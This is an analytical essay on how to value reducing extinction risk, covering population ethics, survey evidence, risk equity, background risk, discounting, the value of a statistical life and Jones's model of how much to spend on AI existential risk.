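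Parfit's main argument against person-affecting principles is the non-identity problem. Suppose a government adopts a risky energy policy that will cause a catastrophe centuries later. The policy also changes how people live, and so who meets whom and when they have children. After a few centuries, nobody alive would have existed without it. The catastrophe kills many of these people, but if their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for them, because without it they would never have been born. Person-affecting principles therefore provide no objection to the policy, and Parfit thought there must be one. In a later talk, he defended what he called the No-Difference view, that such effects are just as bad as they would be if they were worse for someone, though he acknowledged that not everyone had accepted it.

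This argument doesn't establish the total view. Someone could hold that it matters how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but not whether there are any. The total view also implies that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than many billions with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He wanted a theory that avoided both problems and admitted he hadn't found one.

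An evaluator can think that later generations count for something without having a complete theory. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) objected to the Cold War question of whether it was better to be "red or dead" partly because the question left out the effects of nuclear war on future generations.

### What people say about Parfit's comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the gap was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

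Each participant saw one of five versions. The plain version contained only the three outcomes. Another replaced people with zebras, and in a third, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. The fourth added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover if some people survived. In the fifth, humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

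The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They also gave the plain version and the one with the very good future to Oxford students and to people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows what share of those who gave the expected ranking thought the gap between 80% and 100% was greater.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
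|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. The plain version of the question may even overstate support for his own view, because it describes a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, while he wrote of a war that killed 99%. Killing 80% causes only four times as many deaths as killing the remaining 20%, while killing 99% causes 99 times as many as killing the last 1%. Schubert and colleagues chose 80% to make recovery more plausible, which should also make extinction stand out more.

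They concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. Most of the results fit that explanation, although the effect of the sterilization version in the US wasn't statistically significant. But among participants who saw the reminder, half the British and about 60% of the Americans still thought the gap between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying was greater than the gap between 80% and everyone dying. Some of them may not count the absence of future people as a loss. When the same researchers asked 183 Americans in a separate survey whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was close to the midpoint of the scale.

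The answers about a very good future suggest that most people accept Parfit's reasoning when both the recovery and that future are guaranteed, though in reality nobody can guarantee either. The people focused on existential risk accepted it without that guarantee, but they had already chosen the cause, so their answers are better evidence of what motivates them than of who is right.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked a different question from Parfit's: how likely would extinction this century have to be for preventing it to become society's very highest priority? The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. In a later experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of one million people, to bring out how much larger the stakes of extinction are. Their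 median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half, but they gave extinction no higher priority than the other half did when comparing it with issues such as healthcare and education.

Even a 9.5% chance of 8 billion deaths is 760 million expected deaths, or 760 times the toll if the whole city died. Such a high threshold is hard to reconcile with the expected-deaths figure, let alone with a steeper curve, unless respondents doubted that anyone could do much about the risk. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues taught people to multiply a disaster's probability by its consequences, but this also made no detectable difference to their thresholds or priorities.

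### The case for sharing the risk

Anyone who accepts Parfit's claim should think the one-in-a-million project worse than 8,000 certain deaths. The opposite ranking also has serious defenders, who start by appealing to fairness. If the 8,000 deaths would all occur in one town, its residents would bear the entire risk, whereas the extinction project would expose everyone on Earth to the same one-in-a-million chance of dying.

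Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that a preference for spreading risk evenly has a surprising consequence. A case with two people is enough to see why. If one of them is certain to die and the other is safe, there will be exactly one death. If each has an independent 50% chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 25% chance of no deaths and a 25% chance of two. Let v(d) be the utility of d deaths. Someone who prefers the even split, and whose utility depends only on the number of deaths, must think that

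¼v(0) + ½v(1) + ¼v(2) > v(1).

This simplifies to v(0) − v(1) > v(1) − v(2), so the second death must matter less than the first, which is catastrophe acceptance. Nobody with a utility function of this kind can consistently favour both an even spread of independent risks and the avoidance of catastrophes.

People seem to care about spreading risk evenly. Rheinberger and Treich describe an experiment by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin in which 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% chance and the 50 southerners with a 15% chance. The expected number of deaths was ten either way. All but one participant chose equal doses, and their choices almost perfectly matched their views about which option was fairer. Equal doses are technically the more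 catastrophic option, but only slightly, since the standard deviation of the number of deaths is 3.00 instead of 2.96. Probably no one chose them to make a large number of deaths more likely.

Everyone can face the same risk of death without everyone dying together, as they would in extinction. If each of 8 billion people had an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, the number of deaths would almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300. A lottery that picked 8,000 victims would also give everyone the same chance. But a utility function based only on the number of deaths must score the deaths of 8,000 lottery victims the same as the deaths of 8,000 residents of one town. It can't represent a preference for fair chances without also favouring catastrophes. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, later distinguished the fairness of the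 process that exposes people to risk from the fairness of the deaths that result.

Keeney's proof also assumes that one person's death doesn't make another's more likely, but in an extinction everyone dies together. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that this assumption limits the relevance of his result to real catastrophes, and works out when a similar conflict arises if risks are linked.

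Not everyone prefers independent risks to a certain loss. According to Rheinberger and Treich, a 1982 study by Hammerton and colleagues, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked 118 people whether one anonymous member of a group of 100 should die to save the rest, or whether each of the 100 should face an independent 1% risk of death. One hundred approved of the single certain death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

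A stronger egalitarian case for the shared risk is based on how equal people are in the outcome. After 8,000 deaths, the people who died are worse off than the survivors, whereas after extinction nobody is worse off than anybody else. The economist Marc Fleurbaey developed a method that takes this inequality into account. For each possible outcome, he finds the level of wellbeing that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it, then takes the expected value of those levels.

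Suppose each survivor has a wellbeing of 1 and each person who dies has 0, and the measure of inequality uses square roots, again only as an illustration. If one of two people dies, the average of the square roots is ½. Squaring it gives an equivalent level of ¼, which is lower than the average wellbeing of ½ because the outcome is unequal. If a coin toss decides whether both live or both die, the equivalent level is 1 or 0, with an expected value of ½. The shared risk is therefore better than a certain death for one of them.

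For a population of 8 billion, the method counts 8,000 certain deaths as a loss of about two millionths and the one-in-a-million project as a loss of one millionth, so the project is only as bad as about 4,000 certain deaths. In Parfit's comparison, the same calculation makes the war that kills everyone just 0.01% worse than the war that kills 99%, because the inequality between the survivors and the dead offsets most of the value of the 1% surviving. Many people would find that hard to believe, even without considering what the survivors might rebuild.

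### When the simple product is right

Under both the logarithmic curve and Fleurbaey's method, a policy can rank as better even though it raises everyone's risk of death. Under Fleurbaey's method with the square root, a 1.9-in-a-million chance of extinction is better than a lottery that kills 8,000 people, although it nearly doubles each person's chance of dying. On the logarithmic curve, a lottery that kills 100,000 people is better than a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, although it makes each person's chance of dying 12.5 times as high.

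People who cared only about their own survival would object to both choices. If their preferences should decide the matter, the expected-deaths figure is correct, because they would be indifferent between a lottery that kills 8,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies. The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar position by asking what people would choose if they didn't know which person they would be, and his answer was to add up everyone's expected utility. Rheinberger and Treich show that this method treats deaths the same whether they happen together or separately.

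People usually care about more than their own survival. They want their children to outlive them and their work to be of use to someone. People who would be born later can't express a preference. The argument from individual preferences supports multiplying the probability by the number of lives lost only if it leaves these concerns aside.

Another argument for the simple product is that every life should count equally. On the logarithmic curve, one death today counts about half as much as one death did in the mid-1970s, when about 4 billion people were alive, although the victim loses just as much. An agency that deals with thousands of small, unrelated hazards also has a practical reason to minimize expected deaths, because doing so will almost certainly save more lives over the years. That reason doesn't apply to extinction, which can happen only once.

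An evaluator can respect the equal value of lives and still agree with Parfit by keeping the 8 billion deaths as they are and adding a separate amount, J, for everything else that extinction would destroy. If J is measured in deaths that would be equally bad, the loss from the project is

(8 billion + J) ÷ 1 million.

Counting only expected deaths amounts to setting J to zero. If the end of humanity is as bad as another 8 billion deaths, the expected loss is equivalent to 16,000 deaths. That additional badness is just enough to make the gap between Parfit's two wars greater than the gap between peace and the smaller war, provided that the 80 million survivors would recover.

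## Counting the future that extinction would remove

An evaluator who holds the total view has to estimate how many people would live later if humanity survived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known attempt in 2013. He supposed that a billion people would live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. He then considered a tiny cut in existential risk, which is the risk of extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. The cut was one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, and its expected value was

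10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

Bostrom called these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and software minds. On the same assumptions, the expected loss from the project in the running example is 10 billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive and over a million times the expected-deaths figure.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost of such gains using a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids. He assumed the system would halve a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact over the next century. If 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, extinction would destroy 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. The system would save 8 billion of those years in expectation, at $2.50 per year of life. If humanity had only 1,000 years left, the cost would be $4,000 per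 year of life.

Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, updated the calculation for the asteroid search that astronomers have actually carried out, which cost about $600 million. Before the search, the chance that an object at least 10 km across would hit the Earth in the next century was about 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry assumed a 1% chance that such an impact would cause extinction and a 1-in-20 chance that early warning would avert the damage. With these figures fixed, the result depends on how many lives humanity has ahead of it. If humanity stays on Earth and the number is 10¹⁴, the search cost about $18,000 per life saved. If humanity fills the Solar System and the number is 10²⁷, each dollar saved about 500 million lives.

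A more general formula shows what these sums leave out. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh writes the value of the future as

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−δt) u(c_t) S_t dt.

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u is its utility and δ is the discount rate. The survival term S_t is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction, and E stands for expected value. An ordinary disaster lowers c_t for a while, but extinction makes every later term in the sum zero. On the total view, the utility is also multiplied by the number of people alive. Bostrom's product is the special case in which δ is zero, the population never changes and S_t stays at 1 until the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

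### A future that might end anyway

The last of those assumptions is the least plausible. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the total view for the sake of argument and still finds that calculations like Bostrom's greatly overstate what people today can achieve.

His first objection is that the 10⁻⁸ is a change in the chance that humanity lasts the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of lasting that long is (1 − r)^10,000,000, which reaches 10⁻⁸ only if r is below about two in a million. Toby Ord estimates existential risk this century at about one in six. Even this tiny improvement therefore requires risk to fall about 100,000-fold and stay that low. People alive now can affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but have little control over the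 risk a million years from now.

Suppose, then, that they can change only this century's risk. Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives, and let r be the same in every century. The expected value of the future is

V = (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + … = (1 − r)v/r.

If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces a future just like the one it faced at the start. Surviving is therefore worth v + V, which equals v/r. Now cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr, so the gain is

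fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given percentage does not depend on r. When r is high, the cut removes more probability of extinction, but the survivors can expect a shorter future, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century, whether r was 20% or 0.1%.

By contrast, cutting the risk by a fixed amount of probability d is worth dv/r, so it is worth less when the background risk r is high. On Bostrom's figures, v is a billion lives, and cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 50 lives in expectation if r is 20%, or 10,000 if r is 0.1%. Bostrom's own figure for the same cut was 100 million lives.

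The second mistake on Thorstad's list is ignoring background risk. He illustrates it with a 2017 analysis of biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. But with a background risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect about five more centuries instead of 10,000. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life saved. With a background risk of 1%, the cost is between $1,800 and $5,000. The same correction with a 20% background risk would raise Newberry's figure from $18,000 to $36 million per life.

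So someone who argues for the importance of reducing one particular risk by insisting that humanity is in great danger may be weakening their own case. Thorstad thinks many people on both sides of the debate have unknowingly argued for their opponents.

### If the danger passes

The obvious reply is that the risk won't stay the same. Ord and others think humanity is living through a dangerous period, after which the risk will fall and stay very low. Getting humanity through this century would then secure a very long future. The table shows how much this matters, assuming that each century contains 8 billion lives and that someone removes 1% of this century's risk.

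| Risk of extinction | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 80 million |
| 0.1% in every century | 80 million |
| 20% this century, then 0.01% in every later century | 160 billion |
| 20% in each of the next 20 centuries, then 0.01% | 2.4 billion |

The first two rows show the result just derived. In the third row, surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries of human life, and the gain is 2,000 times as large. Almost all of that extra value disappears in the fourth row, because surviving one dangerous century helps little if 19 more follow. The reply therefore depends on the danger ending soon, not just eventually.

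Economic models allow either pattern. Leigh mentions work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which new technology raises risk directly but also gives people more resources to protect themselves. Thorstad is more doubtful, because getting the risk down to one in a million a century would require every generation to make sacrifices mostly for the benefit of later ones, and no generation can punish its successors for giving up.

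But the evaluator needn't be convinced that the danger will pass. With 90% credence in the first row and 10% in the third, the expected gain is about 16 billion lives, nearly all of it from the third. The less likely theory would stop dominating only if its credence fell below about 1 in 2,000. Thorstad's derivation is correct, but it settles how much risk reduction is worth only for someone who is almost certain that risk will stay roughly constant. (Whether such a small credence should have so much influence is the question of fanaticism.)

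### How many people there would be

Thorstad's third objection is that all these calculations keep the population at whatever size the Earth, or the galaxy, could support. But how many people live depends on how many children people choose to have. The global fertility rate was over five children per woman in 1965 and is now about 2.3. In most developed countries, it has for decades been too low to keep the population steady. Demographers expect the world's population to peak before 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion, then decline.

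Michael Geruso and Dean Spears extended the projections much further. If fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. At 1.8, the total is still about 30 billion. William MacAskill, another philosopher, had used a figure of 5 × 10¹⁶.

These projections assume that a trend a few generations old will continue for many centuries. Fertility could recover if groups with large families came to make up most of the population, or if technology made raising children easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly in the high-fertility groups too, and that washing machines and shorter working hours didn't stop the decline. He may be right about the most likely outcome, but an expected value also includes unlikely ones. A 1% chance that the population recovers and stays at 10 billion for a million years would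 add 10¹² lives to the expected total before accounting for background risk, over 30 times as many as the projection itself.

Population dynamics still matter in the most ambitious scenarios. Christian Tarsney modelled a future in which humanity starts to settle other stars in 1,000 years and spreads outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. He compared spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on global health. Preventing extinction was the better choice if the later risk of extinction was below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad kept the rest of the model but gave settlers 1,000 years to fill each planet before moving on to a star five light years away. The risk then had to be below about 0.15% a century for preventing extinction to remain the better choice.

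### Three reasons to discount

Economists often discount future costs and benefits by 3% to 5% a year, which makes those in the distant future count for almost nothing. Whether this is reasonable for extinction depends on the reason for discounting.

One reason to discount future money is economic growth. People in a richer future will get less utility from an extra dollar than people do today. If consumption grows by 2% a year and γ is 2, marginal utility falls by about 4% a year, and an extra dollar in 100 years adds only about a fiftieth as much utility as one now. But growth doesn't make a year of anyone's life less valuable. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that someone can consistently discount future consumption because of growth while giving future wellbeing its full weight.

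A second reason to discount the future is that it might not happen. Leigh's formula already includes this background risk in S_t, and it accounts for growth through u(c_t). That leaves δ to represent only pure time preference, which means counting wellbeing for less merely because it comes later. Anyone who uses a market interest rate for δ counts growth twice.

Suppose that wellbeing continues at a constant rate and that the annual risk of extinction is h. The integral then equals one year's wellbeing divided by δ + h, where δ is the rate of pure time preference. If h is 0.1% and δ is zero, the future is worth 1,000 years of wellbeing at today's rate. If δ is 3%, it is worth about 32 years. Removing the risk of extinction permanently would raise that to only about 33 years, so an evaluator who discounts wellbeing at 3% has little reason to care whether the dangerous period ever ends.

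Few people would accept what such discount rates imply about individuals. Leigh notes in the Australian Treasury address that, at 5% a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives in 500 years. (It would count for about 39 billion.) The same rate makes Christopher Columbus count for more than everyone alive now.

The best case for pure time preference is probably partiality. Parents may put their own children first, and perhaps a generation may put itself first. That would justify giving extra weight to people with some connection to the present, but it wouldn't explain why a stranger born in 3000 should count for over 100 times as much as one born in 3100, which is what a discount rate of 5% a year implies.

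### Where the saved probability goes

Even without discounting, it can be a mistake to multiply the reduction in extinction probability by the average value of the future. Doing so assumes that the probability moves from extinction to the other possible futures in proportion to how likely they already were. But a measure that prevents extinction in 2049 might not raise the chance of a billion-year future, because humanity could go extinct in 2050 instead.

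Suppose that if humanity survives this century, it has a 99% chance of a modest future with 10 billion more lives and a 1% chance of a vast one with 10¹⁶. Averting a one-in-a-million risk of extinction saves about 100 million future lives in expectation if the added probability of survival is split between the two futures in those proportions. If it all goes to the modest future, the expected gain is only 10,000 lives.

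The better assumption depends on the hazard. Deflecting an asteroid leaves the world much as it would have been without one, so there is no special reason to expect the survivors to have poor prospects. A truce that narrowly prevents a nuclear war may leave the same hostile governments with the same weapons, so the people it saves probably have worse prospects than people in a world where war was never close. Thorstad's model already includes part of this effect, because survivors face the same risk again in the next century. An evaluator who has used a high background risk shouldn't reduce the estimate again for the same danger.

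### Smaller disasters can also shrink the future

Parfit's case for treating extinction as special relied on the survivors of a smaller catastrophe being able to rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden examine that assumption with a ratio:

(share of all present and future lives lost) ÷ (share of present lives lost).

For extinction, the ratio is 100% divided by 100%, or 1. For a disaster that kills half of humanity, the ratio is also 1 if the population permanently stays at half the size it would otherwise have been. If the population soon recovers and humanity survives for a long time afterward, the ratio is close to 0.

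The ratio comes from a simple model in which governments care only about people now alive. They spend on each risk until an extra dollar would save the same number of present lives whichever risk it went to. A donor who cares equally about all generations and has a few dollars to add should therefore choose the risk where each present life saved brings the most future lives with it. Real governments don't divide their budgets so neatly, so a risk they have neglected could be a better choice than its ratio suggests.

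Whether the population recovers after a disaster depends on why people have children. In Thomas Malthus's 1798 model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors with more land each would have larger families until the population recovered. If social norms decide family size, it never recovers. The economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro developed a third model, in which parents respond to wages and wealth. A disaster that kills workers raises wages, so parents give up more income when they spend time on children. In Alexandrie and Eden's version of this model, some disasters cause a permanent loss that is proportionally larger than the original one. If a war destroys people and capital in equal proportions, the survivors have as much capital each as before and no economic reason to change how many children they have, so the population stays smaller by the same proportion.

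Malthus's model, the only one of the three that guarantees recovery, fits modern rich countries poorly. But for a smaller disaster to matter about as much as extinction over thousands of years, today's norms and economic conditions would have to last that long, which would be surprising. Alexandrie and Eden ask readers to treat their estimates with considerable caution.

### Futures that are neither excellent nor worthless

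Counting lives also treats all long futures with the same number of lives as equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines a more careful defence of concentrating on survival. On this view, which the paper calls Dichotomy, almost every possible future is either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing people do now could lead to anything in between. If that were true, all that would matter is whether humanity avoids a near-worthless future.

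The paper offers a counterexample to the rule of maximising the chance of survival. Small groups of terrorists will soon have weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If the best available future has a value of 1, refusing the world government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95, so the rule picks the worse option.

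A defender of Dichotomy could say that any decent civilization will eventually find out what is best and do it. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might discover what is best and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. Another defence is that value has an upper limit. Most people wouldn't swap a guaranteed utopia of 100 billion happy people for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, which suggests that the utopia is already close to the limit. But a limit supports Dichotomy only if ordinary futures also get close to it. An upper limit would also undermine Bostrom's arithmetic, in which the ten-quadrillionth life adds as much value as the first.

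The last defence is that the best uses of resources may be so much better than all others that a future without them is nearly worthless. The paper answers that different groups may divide the resources. If one group puts a third of the resources to the best use, the future has about a third of the highest possible value, which is in neither of the two clusters.

The paper argues that extinction isn't the only event whose effects could last for millions of years, because decisions made this century could become permanent. Its examples are a world government, the legal status of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space. This is speculative, but so is the claim that surviving this century would secure a future of a billion years. An evaluator who accepts that claim without much evidence shouldn't dismiss the possibility of permanent decisions for lack of evidence.

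The future could also be worse than nothing. Leigh notes that there may be 1,000 to 100,000 sentient vertebrates for every human, and cites Gary O'Brien's argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish. If so, total wellbeing on Earth might already be negative. O'Brien's argument makes the sign of v uncertain, but it doesn't imply that extinction would be good, because humans are the only species that might one day reduce the suffering.

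That uncertainty can change the result more than any of the corrections so far. If a long future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to be good. If the probabilities are reversed, prolonging it does harm on average. Bad futures count for even more if the evaluator is risk-averse, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued.

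### The running example with a short and a long future

The next table applies these assumptions to the project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone this century. Unless otherwise stated, each century has 8 billion lives, and the people now alive count as the first century's 8 billion. Every life is good, and nothing is discounted.

| Assumption about the future | Lives lost if extinction happens | Expected loss from the project |
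|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| 30 billion more births, then no one | 38 billion | 38,000 |
| 20% risk in every century | 40 billion | 40,000 |
| 0.1% risk in every century | 8 trillion | 8 million |
| 20% risk this century, then 0.01% | 80 trillion | 80 million |
| Bostrom's billion years | 10 quadrillion | 10 billion |

Counting a short future multiplies the expected-deaths figure by about five, a smaller increase than some of the curves for present deaths produced. If the future is long, the present generation hardly affects the total.

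An evaluator who is unsure which row is right should average the losses in the last column, weighted by credence. With 90% credence in a constant 20% risk and 10% in a risk that falls to 0.01% after this century, the expected loss is about 8 million lives. Averaging the later risks first would be a mistake, because their mean of about 18% a century implies a short future and a loss of only about 44,000 lives. The mean probability was enough when extinction was equally bad on every theory, but here the theories differ in how much extinction would remove.

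The count for the 8,000 certain deaths may need correcting as well. The project is worse than those deaths in every row but the first, provided that the population recovers from them. If social norms fix family size and the population never recovers, killing 8,000 of today's 8 billion people also makes every later generation one-millionth smaller. The deaths then remove one-millionth of the whole future, which equals the project's expected loss, so the two are equally bad however long the future is.

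## Working out what a cut in extinction risk is worth

Safety measures cost money, so an agency deciding whether to fund one usually has to express its benefits in money too. For deaths, it can use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Suppose 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 a year in pay to avoid a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of dying at work. Together they would give up $10 million a year for one fewer expected death, so their VSL is $10 million, but this doesn't measure what any of them would pay to avoid certain death.

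Researchers can ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or infer it from their choices. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* mentions two sources for the second method: the extra pay for dangerous jobs and the price of products such as smoke alarms and bike helmets. US agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to rely on surveys. The value of a statistical life in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) rises each year with prices and real incomes, from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025.

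According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a dollar value on the lives that its ozone and fine-particle rules save, because it considers its past estimates too uncertain.

At $10 million per life, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10. The project in the running example imposes that chance on 8 billion people, so removing the risk is worth $80 billion. Multiplying 8,000 expected deaths by $10 million gives the same answer, because the price per life only converts expected deaths into dollars.

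### When incomes differ

Most people in the world are much poorer than Americans and would pay less than $10. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that European income per person and estimates of the European VSL are both about half the American level. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, cites studies in which the VSL rises by 0.5% to 1% for each 1% rise in income. On those figures, someone with a tenth of the average American income would have a VSL of $1 million to $3.2 million and would pay $1 to $3.20 to stop the project.

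The VSL is roughly the utility of being alive divided by the marginal utility of money. It is low for poor people mainly because each dollar matters more to them, so a lower VSL doesn't mean their lives are less valuable. Adding up what everyone would pay therefore gives less than $80 billion, but this total gives more weight to a rich person's death than to a poor person's.

Using $10 million for everyone avoids that problem and makes sense if rich countries are paying, but less so if everyone has to contribute $10, because many people would rather keep the money and accept the risk. The total also depends on whose lives an agency counts. A US agency that counted only the country's 340 million residents would value stopping the project at $3.4 billion.

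### Where multiplication stops working

Multiplying the VSL by the risk works for the running example because $10 is a tiny part of an American's budget. For a 50% risk of death, the same method gives $5 million, which most people don't have. Each further dollar would become much more painful to give up long before they reached that sum.

A utility function can take this into account. Take

u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

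where c is consumption, today's level is 1, and death has a utility of 0. This is a CRRA function with γ = 2, and the 7 sets how much better life is than death. At today's consumption, a year of life has a utility of 6. Marginal utility is 1/c², which is 1 today, so a year of life is worth six years' consumption. That matches Lashkari, who puts the value of a year at about $250,000, or six times annual consumption.

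Now suppose someone faces a risk p of dying, and can remove it by giving up a share s of their consumption for the rest of their life. The most they should pay is the share that leaves them no better or worse off:

7 − 1/(1 − s) = 6(1 − p).

Solving for s gives

s = 6p/(1 + 6p).

Plain multiplication leaves out the denominator and gives 6p.

| Risk removed (p) | Plain multiplication | Share of consumption worth giving up |
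|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0006% | 0.0006% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% |
| 100% | 600% | 86% |

Nobody with this utility function would give up more than six-sevenths of their consumption, even to avoid certain death, because living on the remaining seventh would be as bad as dying.

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, found a similar pattern. They calculated that avoiding the deaths from Covid-19 would be worth giving up 28% of one year's consumption if the virus had a mortality rate of 0.44%, and 41% if the rate was 0.81%. The second risk is 84% higher than the first, but the payment is only 46% higher. The formula above almost reproduces both payments if the 6 is replaced with 87, which is larger because one year's payment protects many years of life.

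The value of a cut also depends on the starting risk. Removing a 1% risk is worth 5.7% of consumption, but cutting a 50% risk to 49% is worth 10.5%, because someone more likely to die soon has less reason to save money for later. Two people who agree on how much a measure would reduce the risk can therefore value it differently if they disagree about the starting risk.

The curve predicts less well how the VSL changes with income. Lashkari shows that when income rises by 1%, the VSL should rise by a percentage equal to γ plus the ratio of consumption to the value of a year of life. With γ = 2 that is about 2.2%, but the studies he cites found only 0.5% to 1%, which implies a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The function 4 + 2√c has a γ of ½ and also makes a year of life worth six years' consumption. Using it barely changes the value of removing a 1% risk, which is 5.9% of consumption, but raises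 the value of removing a 10% risk from 37.5% to 51%.

### Jones's estimate for AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this kind of reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. People cut back on economic activity to avoid it, which cost the United States nearly 4% of its annual output (GDP). Many AI experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount to give up for Covid-19, and he warns against relying too much on the comparison.

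Using the value of a statistical life (VSL) gives a larger sum. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, the $100,000 would be 5% to 10% of income a year, if the money removed the whole risk.

To allow for spending that works less well, Jones imagines a typical person who divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. After that comes a one-time risk of extinction, δ(x), which is smaller the more they have spent. If V is the utility of the rest of their life and β discounts it to the present, they should choose x to maximize

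u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV.

At the best level of spending,

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

This is the first-order condition. The left side is the utility lost by moving one more dollar from consumption to safety, and the right side is the utility gained because that dollar reduces the risk. With s now standing for the share of income that goes on safety, the condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c).

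Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. It plays the same role as the number a in Parson's model of asteroid spending. The last term is the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption a year, it is about 180. Jones takes a 1% risk and what he considers a cautious value of 0.01 for η, which gives

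0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

He concludes that it could be best to spend at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

His full model replaces the guess about η with assumptions about how much spending can reduce the risk. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, lowering it to 0.75%. The best budget is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This budget is much larger than 1.8% mainly because η is 0.275 at that level of spending instead of 0.01.

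Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks between 0% and 2% and values per life between $5 million and $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33% of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or the spending achieved too little. These results exclude future generations. Including one future generation as large as the present one would raise the baseline budget to 29.5% of GDP.

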